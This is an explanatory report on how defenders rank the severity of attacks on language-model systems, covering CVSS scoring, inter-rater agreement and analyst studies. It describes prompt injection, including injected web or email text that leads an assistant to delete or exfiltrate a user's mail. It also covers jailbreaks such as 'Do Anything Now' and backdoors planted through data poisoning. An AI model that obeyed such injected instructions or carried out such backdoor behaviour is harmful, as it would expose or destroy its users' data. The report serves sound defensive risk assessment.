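# Ranking the severity of attack classes on language model systems

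## Attack classes, severity and agreement between raters

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce new text one fragment at a time. Companies build these models into chatbots, email assistants, coding tools and agents (programs in which a model chooses actions, such as running a search or sending a message, and carries them out through other software). People attack these systems in several different ways, and nobody can defend against all of them at once, so defenders rank the attacks by severity. A security team has to decide which weakness to repair first, and a government may have to decide whether a newly reported attack calls for emergency action or a routine fix.

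Defenders can rank attack classes in several ways. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers about a software flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Attack trees break an attacker's goal into steps, and polls and panels collect expert judgment. Do different people using the same method get the same order, and does that order match the attacks' actual effects? Answering either question first requires definitions of the attack classes and of "severe", and a way to measure agreement.

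### The main classes of attack

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a mechanism. The best known is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write a model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the application), u is the user's message, and d is everything the system fetches, such as documents, web pages and the output of other programs. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as material to work on, but it receives all three as one run of text and does not reliably keep them apart.

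In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into u. *LLM01*, an entry in the list of top risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, gives the example of someone who tells a customer-support chatbot to forget all its earlier instructions and query private data stores. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in d. In OWASP's example, a web page contains an instruction to delete the reader's emails. An innocent user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarise the page, and the assistant deletes the emails.

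A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the "Do Anything Now" text from ChatGPT's early days, which users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. A jailbreak that works this broadly is called "universal", while others work for only one or a few requests.

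In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data, or in a store of documents that it consults, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one practical route. Publishers often release a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the contents of their pages. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, typing a certain word might switch off the model's refusals. An attacker can also build a backdoor into a finished model and offer that model for others to use. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived further training, including safety training.

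Two more classes of attack are used to obtain information. In model extraction, the attacker sends specially built queries to learn a model's design or its parameters, the numbers set during training. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered the previously unknown width of commercial models' internal layers, along with one layer of parameters. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, if a clinic trains a model on its patient notes, an outsider who has a note about one person can test whether the model predicts the note's wording unusually well. If it does, that person was probably a patient there.

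| Attack class | What the attacker needs | Stage | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user's access to the system | Use | The application's operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control of a page, file or message that the model reads | Use | The user |
| Jailbreak | A user's access to the system | Use | Outsiders, if the answer helps someone to hurt them |
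| Data poisoning and backdoors | Control of some training data or stored documents, or of the model itself | Mostly training, with the harm appearing in use | Anyone who relies on the model |
| Model extraction | Permission to send queries | Use | The model's developer |
| Membership inference | Permission to send queries, and a record to test | Use | The person whom the record describes |

The last column shows why any single ranking is problematic. A developer who ranks model extraction near the top and a hospital that ranks it at the bottom may both be right about their own losses.

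### Different borders, different rankings

Writers classify attacks differently, and they disagree most about jailbreaks and prompt injection. An earlier edition of OWASP's list gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) makes jailbreaks one category within prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues group jailbreaks and direct injections under the wider category of direct prompting attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack research, limits prompt injection to instructions that arrive through external sources, which excludes direct injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.

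Damianakis and Psounis draw what is probably the clearest distinction between jailbreaks and injections. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. They define an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user with the attacker's text. The two classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Forcing a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks no safety rule of the model. A trick question sent to a model with no application around it can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because it overrides nobody's instructions.

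Sources also draw the boundaries of other attack classes differently. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes changing a model's weights (its parameters), which need not involve a prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) counts data poisoning as one of seven families of jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues restrict data poisoning to training data, and classify the poisoning of a system's document store as indirect prompt injection.

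The definition of prompt injection can change how attack classes rank. Suppose a year has five jailbreaks, four poisonings and three indirect injections. The OWASP definition counts jailbreaks as prompt injection, so prompt injection ranks first with eight cases and poisoning second with four. With the definition in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, jailbreaks rank first, poisoning second and prompt injection last. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking across 712 papers and 472 mentions of prompt injection across 192 papers, and a wider definition of prompt injection would presumably have narrowed that gap.

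### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences are if an attack succeeds. Likelihood is the chance that someone tries the attack and it works. Risk combines the two. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk in essentially the same way, as depending on how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it varies too much between uses.

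The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose one attack has a 30% chance of succeeding against a company in a given year and would cost it $10,000, while another has a 0.1% chance and would cost $2 million. The second attack is 200 times more severe, but the first carries more risk because its expected annual loss is $3,000, compared with $2,000 for the second. Ranking by either measure is valid, but a list is nearly useless if readers can't tell which one it uses.

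People often mix severity with likelihood. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, explain the need for ranking by contrasting prompt injection, a higher priority because it is easy to carry out and widely applicable, with backdoors, which take more skill but can do serious long-term damage. Ease belongs to likelihood and damage to severity, so the contrast does not by itself rank one attack above the other. CNAS proposes judging the severity of a jailbreak on four axes, including "diffusion", which is how many people can obtain or reproduce it. This is useful to know in a crisis, but it is mostly a matter of likelihood, so a rater who separates likelihood from severity will score the same jailbreak differently from one who follows the CNAS scheme.

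Tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal. This rate can be very different from the likelihood that matters for risk, which is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public attack competitions had succeeded, but an attacker who can automate attempts with little effort can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, then 100 attempts would give a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 87%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a defender may notice the early ones.

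### Flaws, techniques and classes

Rankings also differ in what they rank. The smallest unit is a flaw in one product. Publicly known flaws usually get an identifier called a CVE number. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), for example, is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data through prompt injection without the user clicking on anything. A rater who scores EchoLeak can look up what data Copilot could reach and what the attacker had to do.

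A technique is a method that works against many products, so the rater has to imagine a setting for it. The same injected sentence may produce a flattering summary of a job applicant's résumé in one system and an unauthorised purchase in another, depending on what each system can do. Catalogues also differ in how broadly they define a technique. MITRE lists all prompt injection as one technique, *LLM Prompt Injection*, with subtechniques below it.

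A class is broader still, and its members can differ greatly. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions, including whether the text sits in trusted or untrusted content, whether the attacker has split it into pieces, whether it aims to change the agent itself, and whether the user's original task still gets done. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by how attackers build them and identify six mechanisms, which real attacks often combine.

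A score for a class is always a summary of many scores, and somebody has to choose how to summarize them. For example, one class might have three known attacks with severities of 2, 2 and 9, and another might have three with severities of 5, 5 and 5. The second class is worse on average (5 against 4.3), but the first is worse if classes are judged by their most severe attack (9 against 5). Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored individual attacks. They assembled 56 published ones, eight for each of seven types, with jailbreaks split into two types according to whether the attacker can see inside the model. They gave priority to attacks from recent research or with practical demonstrations, which is reasonable but doesn't produce a random sample, so any statement about a type depends on which eight attacks represent it.

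### Measuring agreement

People can disagree about how severe an attack is even when they agree on which attack they are discussing. In June 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic described a reported way round the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the US Commerce Department considered it serious enough to bar all foreign nationals from using the model. Disagreement between two parties over one attack is easy to see, but finding it among ten raters and fifty attacks requires statistics.

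Inter-rater reliability is how far different raters give the same item the same score or rank. (Test-retest consistency is the same idea for one rater on two occasions.) The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, but chance can inflate it. If two raters each call 90 out of 100 flaws "high" and the other 10 "low", they will agree on about 82 by chance alone, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

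Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. With A for the observed share of agreement and C for the share expected by chance,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

If those two raters agree on 84 of the 100 flaws, percent agreement is 84%, which looks high, but κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. For ordered labels, such as low, medium and high, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

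Numerical scores call for the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the real differences between items with the noise that raters add. One common form is

ICC = I / (I + R + E)

where I is the variance between items, R is the variance that comes from some raters being harsher than others, and E is whatever variance is left. With I = 4, R = 1 and E = 1, the ICC is 0.67. A second form leaves out R and here gives 0.8. It suits rankings better, since a rater who scores everything two points too high still puts the items in the right order. Either way, the ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. Give the same people a batch of very similar flaws, so that I falls to 1, and the first figure drops to 0.33 although nobody has become any less careful.

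For rankings proper, the usual measure is Kendall's W. Add up the ranks that each item received from all the raters. If the raters agree, these sums will lie far apart, and if they disagree the sums will bunch together. For m raters and n items with no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared distances between each item's rank sum and the average rank sum. W runs from 0 to 1.

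Suppose three raters rank three classes of attack, with 1 as the worst:

| | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank sum | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The average rank sum is 6, so S = (4 − 6)² + (8 − 6)² + (6 − 6)² = 8, and W = (12 × 8) / (9 × 24) = 0.44.

A W of 0.44 reflects much weaker agreement than its position nearly halfway to 1 suggests. The average correlation between pairs of raters, (mW − 1) / (m − 1), is only 0.17, and raters A and C have a negative correlation of −0.5. Three people ranking at random would reach a W of 0.44 or more in 13 cases out of 36. With a panel this small, only complete agreement, which chance produces once in 36 times, would pass the conventional 5% test. The rank sums give a clear order (injection, then poisoning, then jailbreak), but the order alone doesn't show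 how weak the agreement is.

### Reliability and validity

Validity is how far a ranking matches what it should measure, and reliability does not guarantee it. Suppose three analysts at a software company rank the threats to an in-house coding assistant, and all three copy their order from the same well-known list: injection first, jailbreak second, poisoning third. W is 1. Over the following year, poisoned training data leads the assistant to suggest insecure code, and an expensive breach follows. A jailbreak causes some embarrassment. Attempts at injection achieve nothing, because this assistant reads nothing from outside the company and cannot act on its own. The correct order was the reverse of the one all three analysts gave. They agreed because they shared a source, so agreement among raters who have all read the same things is weaker evidence of validity than it looks.

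Disagreement between raters does limit how accurate their severity rankings can be. If raters put the same items in conflicting orders, using the same definition of severity and for the same system, at most one of those orders is correct. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and what it should measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.49, even a well-designed score could not correlate with real harm at more than 0.7.

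Judging a ranking method therefore requires checking whether different raters who use it agree, whether the order stays the same when the input changes slightly, and whether the order matches outcomes. The second check is easy to overlook. In the three-rater example, if rater B only swaps second and third place, jailbreak and poisoning tie with rank sums of 7. Changing one answer or one weight can also produce a tie between numerical scores.

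Outcomes are the hardest of the three to check, because few incidents are recorded and the number in any one year depends heavily on chance. OWASP's list of August 2026 again ranked prompt injection first, despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The practitioners behind the list may overrate injection, victims may fail to notice or report it, or the worst cases may be still to come. Incident counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

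## How CVSS calculates a score, and what its arithmetic assumes

CVSS is the most widely adopted standard for rating the severity of software flaws, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). A US government advisory council commissioned a working group to design such a system in 2003, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, has maintained it since 2005. Version 3.1 dates from 2019 and version 4.0 from November 2023. CVSS was designed for ordinary software and hardware, but OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends it to AI agents, so weaknesses in CVSS's arithmetic can carry over to AIVSS.

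An analyst scores a flaw by answering a fixed set of questions, called metrics. The main result is the base score, which covers properties that don't change over time or between customers. Further metrics can adjust it for new information or for a particular organisation, but most organisations that publish scores give only the base score.

### The eight metrics of version 3.1

Each answer has a numeric weight, and a higher weight means a higher score.

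| Metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low is 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
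| User Interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can block use of the system | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

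The first four metrics measure exploitability, or how easy the attack is, and the last three measure impact. The remaining metric, Scope, depends on security authorities, which FIRST defines as mechanisms, such as applications or operating systems, that control who may use which resources. Scope is Changed if a flaw in something under one authority does damage under another.

Analysts must also make some pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw and, if an attack works only in a certain configuration, that the product is in that configuration.

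### From eight answers to one number

The formula first combines the three impact answers into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Each extra kind of damage adds less than the one before. One High answer gives an ISS of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. The next step depends on Scope:

Impact (Scope Unchanged) = 6.42 × ISS

Impact (Scope Changed) = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

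The fifteenth power looks alarming but does very little for most flaws. It takes off about 0.0003 points when ISS is 0.56, and about 0.6 points when all three impacts are High. Exploitability is a simple product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Scope is Unchanged, the base score is Impact plus Exploitability. If Scope is Changed, that sum is multiplied by 1.08. In both cases, the formula caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

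FIRST labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. The eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations of answers, but the scale has only 101 values, so many different flaws must share a score.

### One mail leak, two scores

Suppose an attacker emails hidden instructions to someone whose mail program includes an AI assistant. The assistant reads the message, follows the instructions and sends the contents of the mailbox to the attacker. This is an indirect prompt injection, and most of its CVSS metrics are easy to score. The attack comes over the internet (AV: Network), and the attacker needs no account on the system (PR: None). The confidentiality impact is High because the attacker gets the contents of the mailbox. The integrity and availability impacts are None because nothing in the mailbox changes and the service keeps running. Assume the attack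 works reliably (AC: Low).

That leaves User Interaction and Scope. One analyst answers Required and Unchanged, and another answers None and Changed.

| Step | Required, Unchanged | None, Changed |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 7.52 × 0.531 − 3.25 × 0.54¹⁵ = 3.993 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 |
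| Total | 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430 | 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510 |
| Base score | 6.5 (Medium) | 8.6 (High) |

The mixed readings fall in between. None with Unchanged gives 7.5, and Required with Changed gives 7.4.

Both analysts have a reasonable argument about User Interaction. FIRST reserves Required for attacks that need a user to take some action before they can succeed. If the assistant reads the hostile message because its owner asked for a summary of the inbox, the owner took such an action. None is correct if the assistant sorts new mail as it arrives, because no user acted. The choice is harder when the owner asks about next week's meetings and the assistant comes across the hostile message while searching. The literal wording favours Required, but the owner never opened the message or clicked a link, and the attacker only had to wait for someone to use the product normally.

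Scope is just as debatable. The first analyst can argue that the owner gave the assistant permission to read the mailbox, so one set of access rules governs both and the attack crossed no boundary. The second can point out that FIRST counts a database as part of an application if that application alone uses it. The owner's phone also reads this mailbox, so the mailbox is arguably a separate component with its own access rules.

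Both scores also assume that Attack Complexity is Low. FIRST reserves that rating for attacks with "repeatable success", but many injections work only some of the time. If both analysts choose High instead, their scores drop to 5.3 and 6.8, both Medium.

Professionals disagree about the same two metrics, Scope and User Interaction, in ordinary software. For the flaw CVE-2020-4107, the vendor HCL scored Scope as Changed, while NIST scored it as Unchanged because it could not identify a crossed boundary (NIST, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 07/28/2022*, 2022). For CVE-2022-27562, HCL chose Unchanged and NIST chose Changed (NIST, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 11/04/2025*, 2025). The security company Zscaler scored CVE-2023-28799 as needing no user interaction, but NIST scored interaction as Required because it had identified browsing, link clicking or the handling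 of a file (NIST, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025*, 2025). These are single cases, but Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues found inconsistent answers on both metrics among 196 CVSS users (*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2024).

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) removes the Scope metric. The analyst now answers the three impact questions twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems that the attack damages through it. User Interaction can be None, Passive or Active. Passive covers ordinary use, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered, and Active covers deliberate steps, such as importing a file or dismissing a warning. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that happen to exist where the product runs, so Attack Complexity now covers only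 defences that the attacker must get round.

Passive seems to describe someone who asks for an inbox summary well, so version 4.0 should settle some arguments about the mail leak. The argument about Scope remains in a new form, though, because the analyst must decide whether the mailbox belongs to the vulnerable system. FIRST treats two systems as one if one serves only the other, which suggests that the mailbox is separate. But FIRST also treats a product that serves a purpose for its customer as a system, so a company that sells mail and an assistant together could argue that they are one system.

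The scoring changed even more, because FIRST stopped multiplying weights and built a ranking instead. Its working group sorted about 15 million possible sets of answers, including those about threats and local conditions, into 270 groups of comparable severity. Experts compared examples from different groups, and the working group used their comparisons to put all 270 in order. With further expert advice, it set the boundaries between severity bands, such as Low and Medium. Finally, it spread the groups in each band across that band's range of scores.

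A lookup table now gives the score for the most severe answers in each group, and the calculator subtracts a little for milder ones. To work out how much, it divides the answers into parts, such as ease of access or damage to the vulnerable system. For each part, it takes the gap between this group's score and the next group's score down, and multiplies it by how far the answers are from the top of their own group, as a fraction. It then subtracts the average of these amounts. In a simplified case with two parts, suppose the group's top score is 8.0. If the answers are halfway down the first part, where the gap is 1.2, and at the top of the second, the amounts are 0.6 and 0. Their average is 0.3, so the score is 7.7.

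Two analysts scoring the mail leak can put it in different groups if one answers Passive for User Interaction and places the mailbox inside the vulnerable system, while the other answers None and places it outside. Damage to the vulnerable system is worse in the first group, but the attack is easier and damage elsewhere is worse in the second, so the order of the two groups depends on how the experts weighed these differences.

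### Arithmetic on ordered labels

The answers to most CVSS metrics are ordinal. High is worse than Low, for example, but by no fixed amount. In a 2018 report, Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that the version 3 formula multiplies and adds these labels as if they were quantities, which they compared to adding "fastest" to "fastest". They wanted evidence that a formula of this kind was justified at all, whatever its exact numbers, and found none in the specification.

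The same five researchers returned to the subject in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021). According to Wunder and colleagues, the article criticises CVSS for leaving out context and the consequences for human life, for example when a flaw affects a medical device. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues had already proposed their own alternative, SSVC, in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019). SSVC is a decision tree that ends in an action and needs no arithmetic.

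The objection matters for rankings because a small change to one weight can reverse the order of two flaws. Suppose two flaws are equally easy to exploit, with the highest weight for every exploitability metric and Scope Unchanged. One leaks everything but does no other damage (C: High), and scores 7.5. The other does limited damage of all three kinds (C, I and A: Low), and scores 7.3. If the weight for Low rose from 0.22 to 0.25, it would still be far below the weight for High, but the second flaw would score 7.6 and overtake the first. Both weights for Low keep the labels in the same order, so the choice between them needs some other justification.

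FIRST outlines where the weights came from. Members of its CVSS Special Interest Group described real flaws with the metrics and assigned each to a severity level. The consulting firm Deloitte & Touche then adjusted the formula until its scores matched those levels as closely as possible. FIRST accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination that the members considered High could score as low as 6.6. Correcting one deviation tended to cause worse ones elsewhere.

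At least in an earlier version, CVSS aimed for well-spread scores as well as accurate ones. The CVSS-SIG (the same Special Interest Group) wrote in its history of version 2 that scores tended to bunch together in a few places, and that it had been reworking the formulas to spread them out better. A wider spread makes flaws easier to rank, whether or not their severity differs by that much.

### Does the formula match its makers' judgment?

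Defenders of CVSS can reply that the formula is a compact substitute for a very long table of expert opinions and was never meant to do arithmetic on meanings. On this view, the fair test is whether the formula reproduces those opinions. Mell and colleagues ran that test on version 3.1, and Spring was the second author despite his earlier criticism.

Twelve members of the Special Interest Group compared, in pairs, the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. For each pair, they marked one combination as equal to, worse than or much worse than the other. They were told to use personal judgment and ignore existing CVSS scores. A program turned each expert's answers into a ranking, and a voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one.

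The researchers then looked for scores that followed the merged order while staying as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. The average difference was 0.13 points. When they chose scores to minimize the largest difference, that difference was 0.40 points. All but one of the 66 combinations stayed in the same severity band.

This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the scores are right. All twelve experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS and presumably knew its scores, whatever the instructions said. They also supplied only an order and some rough gaps, and the program chose the actual numbers to be near the CVSS scores. So the result supports the order of the scores much better than it supports the size of the gap between, say, 6.5 and 8.6.

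The close match also hides a lot of individual disagreement. Mell and colleagues found that, on average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of the pairs and put the two combinations in opposite orders for 14.4%. One expert repeated the exercise and gave different answers for 27.9% of the pairs. The experts were comparing combinations whose metric values were already set, so none of the disagreement came from questions such as whether Scope had changed.

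Version 4.0 answers part of the objection, since its order comes directly from expert comparisons. But its calculator still treats a move from High to Low as equal to a move from Low to None. FIRST intended to keep these adjustments smaller than the experts' own uncertainty, which limits the resulting error, but a score of 8 still doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 4.

### Severity is not risk

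FIRST responds to many critics that people use the base score for the wrong purpose. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says that the base score deliberately assumes the worst about where a product runs. It says users should then adjust the score for known threats and their own systems, and that those who don't may set the wrong priorities. Version 4.0 has separate labels for these scores, such as CVSS-B for a base score alone and CVSS-BTE for one that also includes threats and environment.

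The adjustment can be large. Version 3.1 lets an organisation rate how much it depends on confidentiality, and the formula multiplies the confidentiality weight by 0.5 for Low or 1.5 for High. The reading of the mail leak that gave 6.5 falls to 4.7 for a company whose mail contains little of importance and rises to 8.3 for a law firm that would face catastrophe if its mail leaked. This 3.6-point gap is wider than the one between the two analysts, although it involves no disagreement about the flaw.

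A CVSS base score can be far from the opinion of the people who know a product best. *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), a blog post by a contributor to the data-transfer tool curl, describes a flaw that curl's security team rated Low because it needed a special set of circumstances. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 9.1. Part of the gap may come from FIRST's rule that analysts must assume the system is in the vulnerable configuration, which means a flaw loses no points for needing an unusual setup.

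Telling users to adjust the score helps only if they do it. Art Manion, one of Spring's co-authors, says that misuse is widespread and that too many organisations treat base scores as a measure of their own risk (TechTarget, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*).

The base score also combines severity with exploitability, which can contribute up to 3.9 points, or 4.2 if Scope is Changed. FIRST gives network attacks a higher weight because more people could carry them out, which suggests that an attack is more likely, not that it is more harmful. In the mail example, changing User Interaction from Required to None raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5, even though the same mail leaks. To compare consequences alone, an analyst would do better to look at the impact answers than at the total.

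The total also cannot serve as a risk estimate, because risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, and CVSS 3.1 adds exploitability to impact. For example, a minor leak that anyone can cause over the internet scores 5.3, while a total compromise that requires physical access scores 6.8, with the other exploitability answers the same. Multiplying each case's sub-scores gives about 5.5 and 5.4, which reverses the order.

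Teams sometimes add the missing likelihood with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one axis, severity bands on the other and a rating in each cell. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a team measures loss as a share of the worst possible loss, and splits both likelihood and loss into "low" and "high" at 0.5. An attack that is low on both is rated Low, and an attack that is high on only one is rated Medium.

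| Attack | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Likelihood × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Attack A carries the most risk and gets the lowest rating. Cox found that risk matrices are least reliable when likely events are mild and severe events are rare, and that they can then do worse than choosing at random. Attacks on language models may well follow this pattern, if most easy injections do little damage and a rare backdoor does a great deal. Narrower bands reduce the errors but cannot remove them, because attacks within one cell can still differ.

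### From single flaws to classes

CVSS scores a flaw in a particular product, and the right metric values for a class of attack vary between products. For example, three assistants might all be open to indirect prompt injection, with User Interaction Required and Scope Unchanged for each. If the attacker can only slant the wording of a web summary (I: Low), the score is 4.3. The mail leak (C: High) scores 6.5. If the assistant can also rewrite and delete mail (C: High, I: High), the score is 8.1. An injection that needs no user interaction, changes scope and has High for all three impacts scores 10.0. Scores for this one class cover most of the scale, and they depend mainly on what the assistant can do.

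MITRE designed a separate system, the Common Weakness Scoring System (*CWSS v1.0*), to score kinds of software mistakes rather than individual flaws. Users can add details about their business and how exposed their software is. This makes the scores more useful to them, but also means two organisations may rank the same weaknesses differently.

Any ranking of classes by score depends on how someone combines the scores of individual flaws. Suppose three flaws in one class score 9.8, 3.0 and 3.0, and three in another score 7.0, 7.0 and 6.0. The first class ranks higher by maximum score, but the second ranks higher by mean score.

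| Summary | First class | Second class | Worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9.8 | 7.0 | First |
| Mean | 5.3 | 6.7 | Second |
| Median | 3.0 | 7.0 | Second |
| Number rated Critical | 1 | 0 | First |
| Number rated High or Critical | 1 | 2 | Second |

The maximum score is useful to a defender whose attackers can pick the most damaging flaw, provided the flaw exists in the defender's product. The median score describes a typical flaw, which is more useful to someone estimating how much repair work a class will cause.

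The mean is the hardest to defend, because it depends on distances between scores that CVSS does not establish. Suppose 9.8 becomes 20 and the other scores stay the same. Every flaw keeps its rank, but the mean of the first class rises to 8.7, which makes that class rank worse than the second. The comparisons by maximum and by median do not change. Ruling out such a scale would take evidence about how much worse one flaw is than another, but the experts behind CVSS mostly judged only which was worse.

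## Experiments in which people score the same vulnerabilities

The CVSS formula gives the same score for the same answers, so two analysts can reach different scores only if they answer its questions differently. Several research teams have measured how often this happens by giving people written descriptions of real flaws to score. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary software.

### Where 196 users disagreed

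Wunder and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They first asked three specialists which CVSS questions caused arguments at work, and then had 18 experienced users score ten flaws. From the replies they chose three metrics: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. In the winter of 2020–21, 196 people who used CVSS in their jobs each used version 3.1 to score four flaws from a set of eight. They had used CVSS for about six years on average.

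The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so their results show how far people disagree on those, not on the average flaw. The flaws were still of common types, including the three at the top of MITRE's 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses.

Two of the flaws were forms of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's code runs in someone else's browser through a trusted website. In reflected XSS, the victim must open a link that the attacker prepared. In stored XSS, the attacker leaves the code on the site, and it runs for anyone who visits the page. FIRST's guidance sets User Interaction to Required for both. Of the 97 participants, 73 agreed for reflected XSS, but only 57 agreed for stored XSS, with the other 40 choosing None.

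Two more flaws, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in Google Chrome, let a malicious PDF run an attacker's code. FIRST scores Attack Vector as Local for Acrobat, because the flaw is in a program that opens documents on the victim's machine, and as Network for Chrome. Of 99 participants, 39 chose Network for Acrobat and 29 chose Local for Chrome. Both flaws come from FIRST's worked examples, so participants could have looked up the official answers.

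Participants did even worse on Scope. The reference answer was Changed for both kinds of XSS, and 39% of participants chose it each time. For the Acrobat flaw, the Chrome flaw and an SQL injection (in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input), the reference answer was Unchanged, but 35% to 39% chose Changed. Participants chose Changed about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their answers carried almost no information. One participant compared people's opinions on Scope to coin tosses.

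Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient:

F = 1 − V / R

Here V is the variance of the participants' answers, and R is the variance expected if everyone chose each option with equal probability. An F of 1 means perfect agreement. F was 0.25 for User Interaction in reflected XSS and 0.02 in stored XSS, and it was below 0.1 for Scope in all five flaws analysed. F also depends on how far apart the options are. In a flaw that let an attacker intercept a banking app's traffic, 66 people chose Network and 29 chose Adjacent, much like the 70 to 29 split for Chrome. But Adjacent is one step down from Network and Local is two, so F was 0.75 for the banking app and 0.33 for Chrome.

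Like the three metrics, Attack Complexity was unreliable. The researchers left it out of their main analysis because it depends heavily on context, but the study's published counts, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, include it. Participants split 51 to 48 between Low and High for the Acrobat vulnerability, and 43 to 56 for the Chrome one.

### From answers to severity bands

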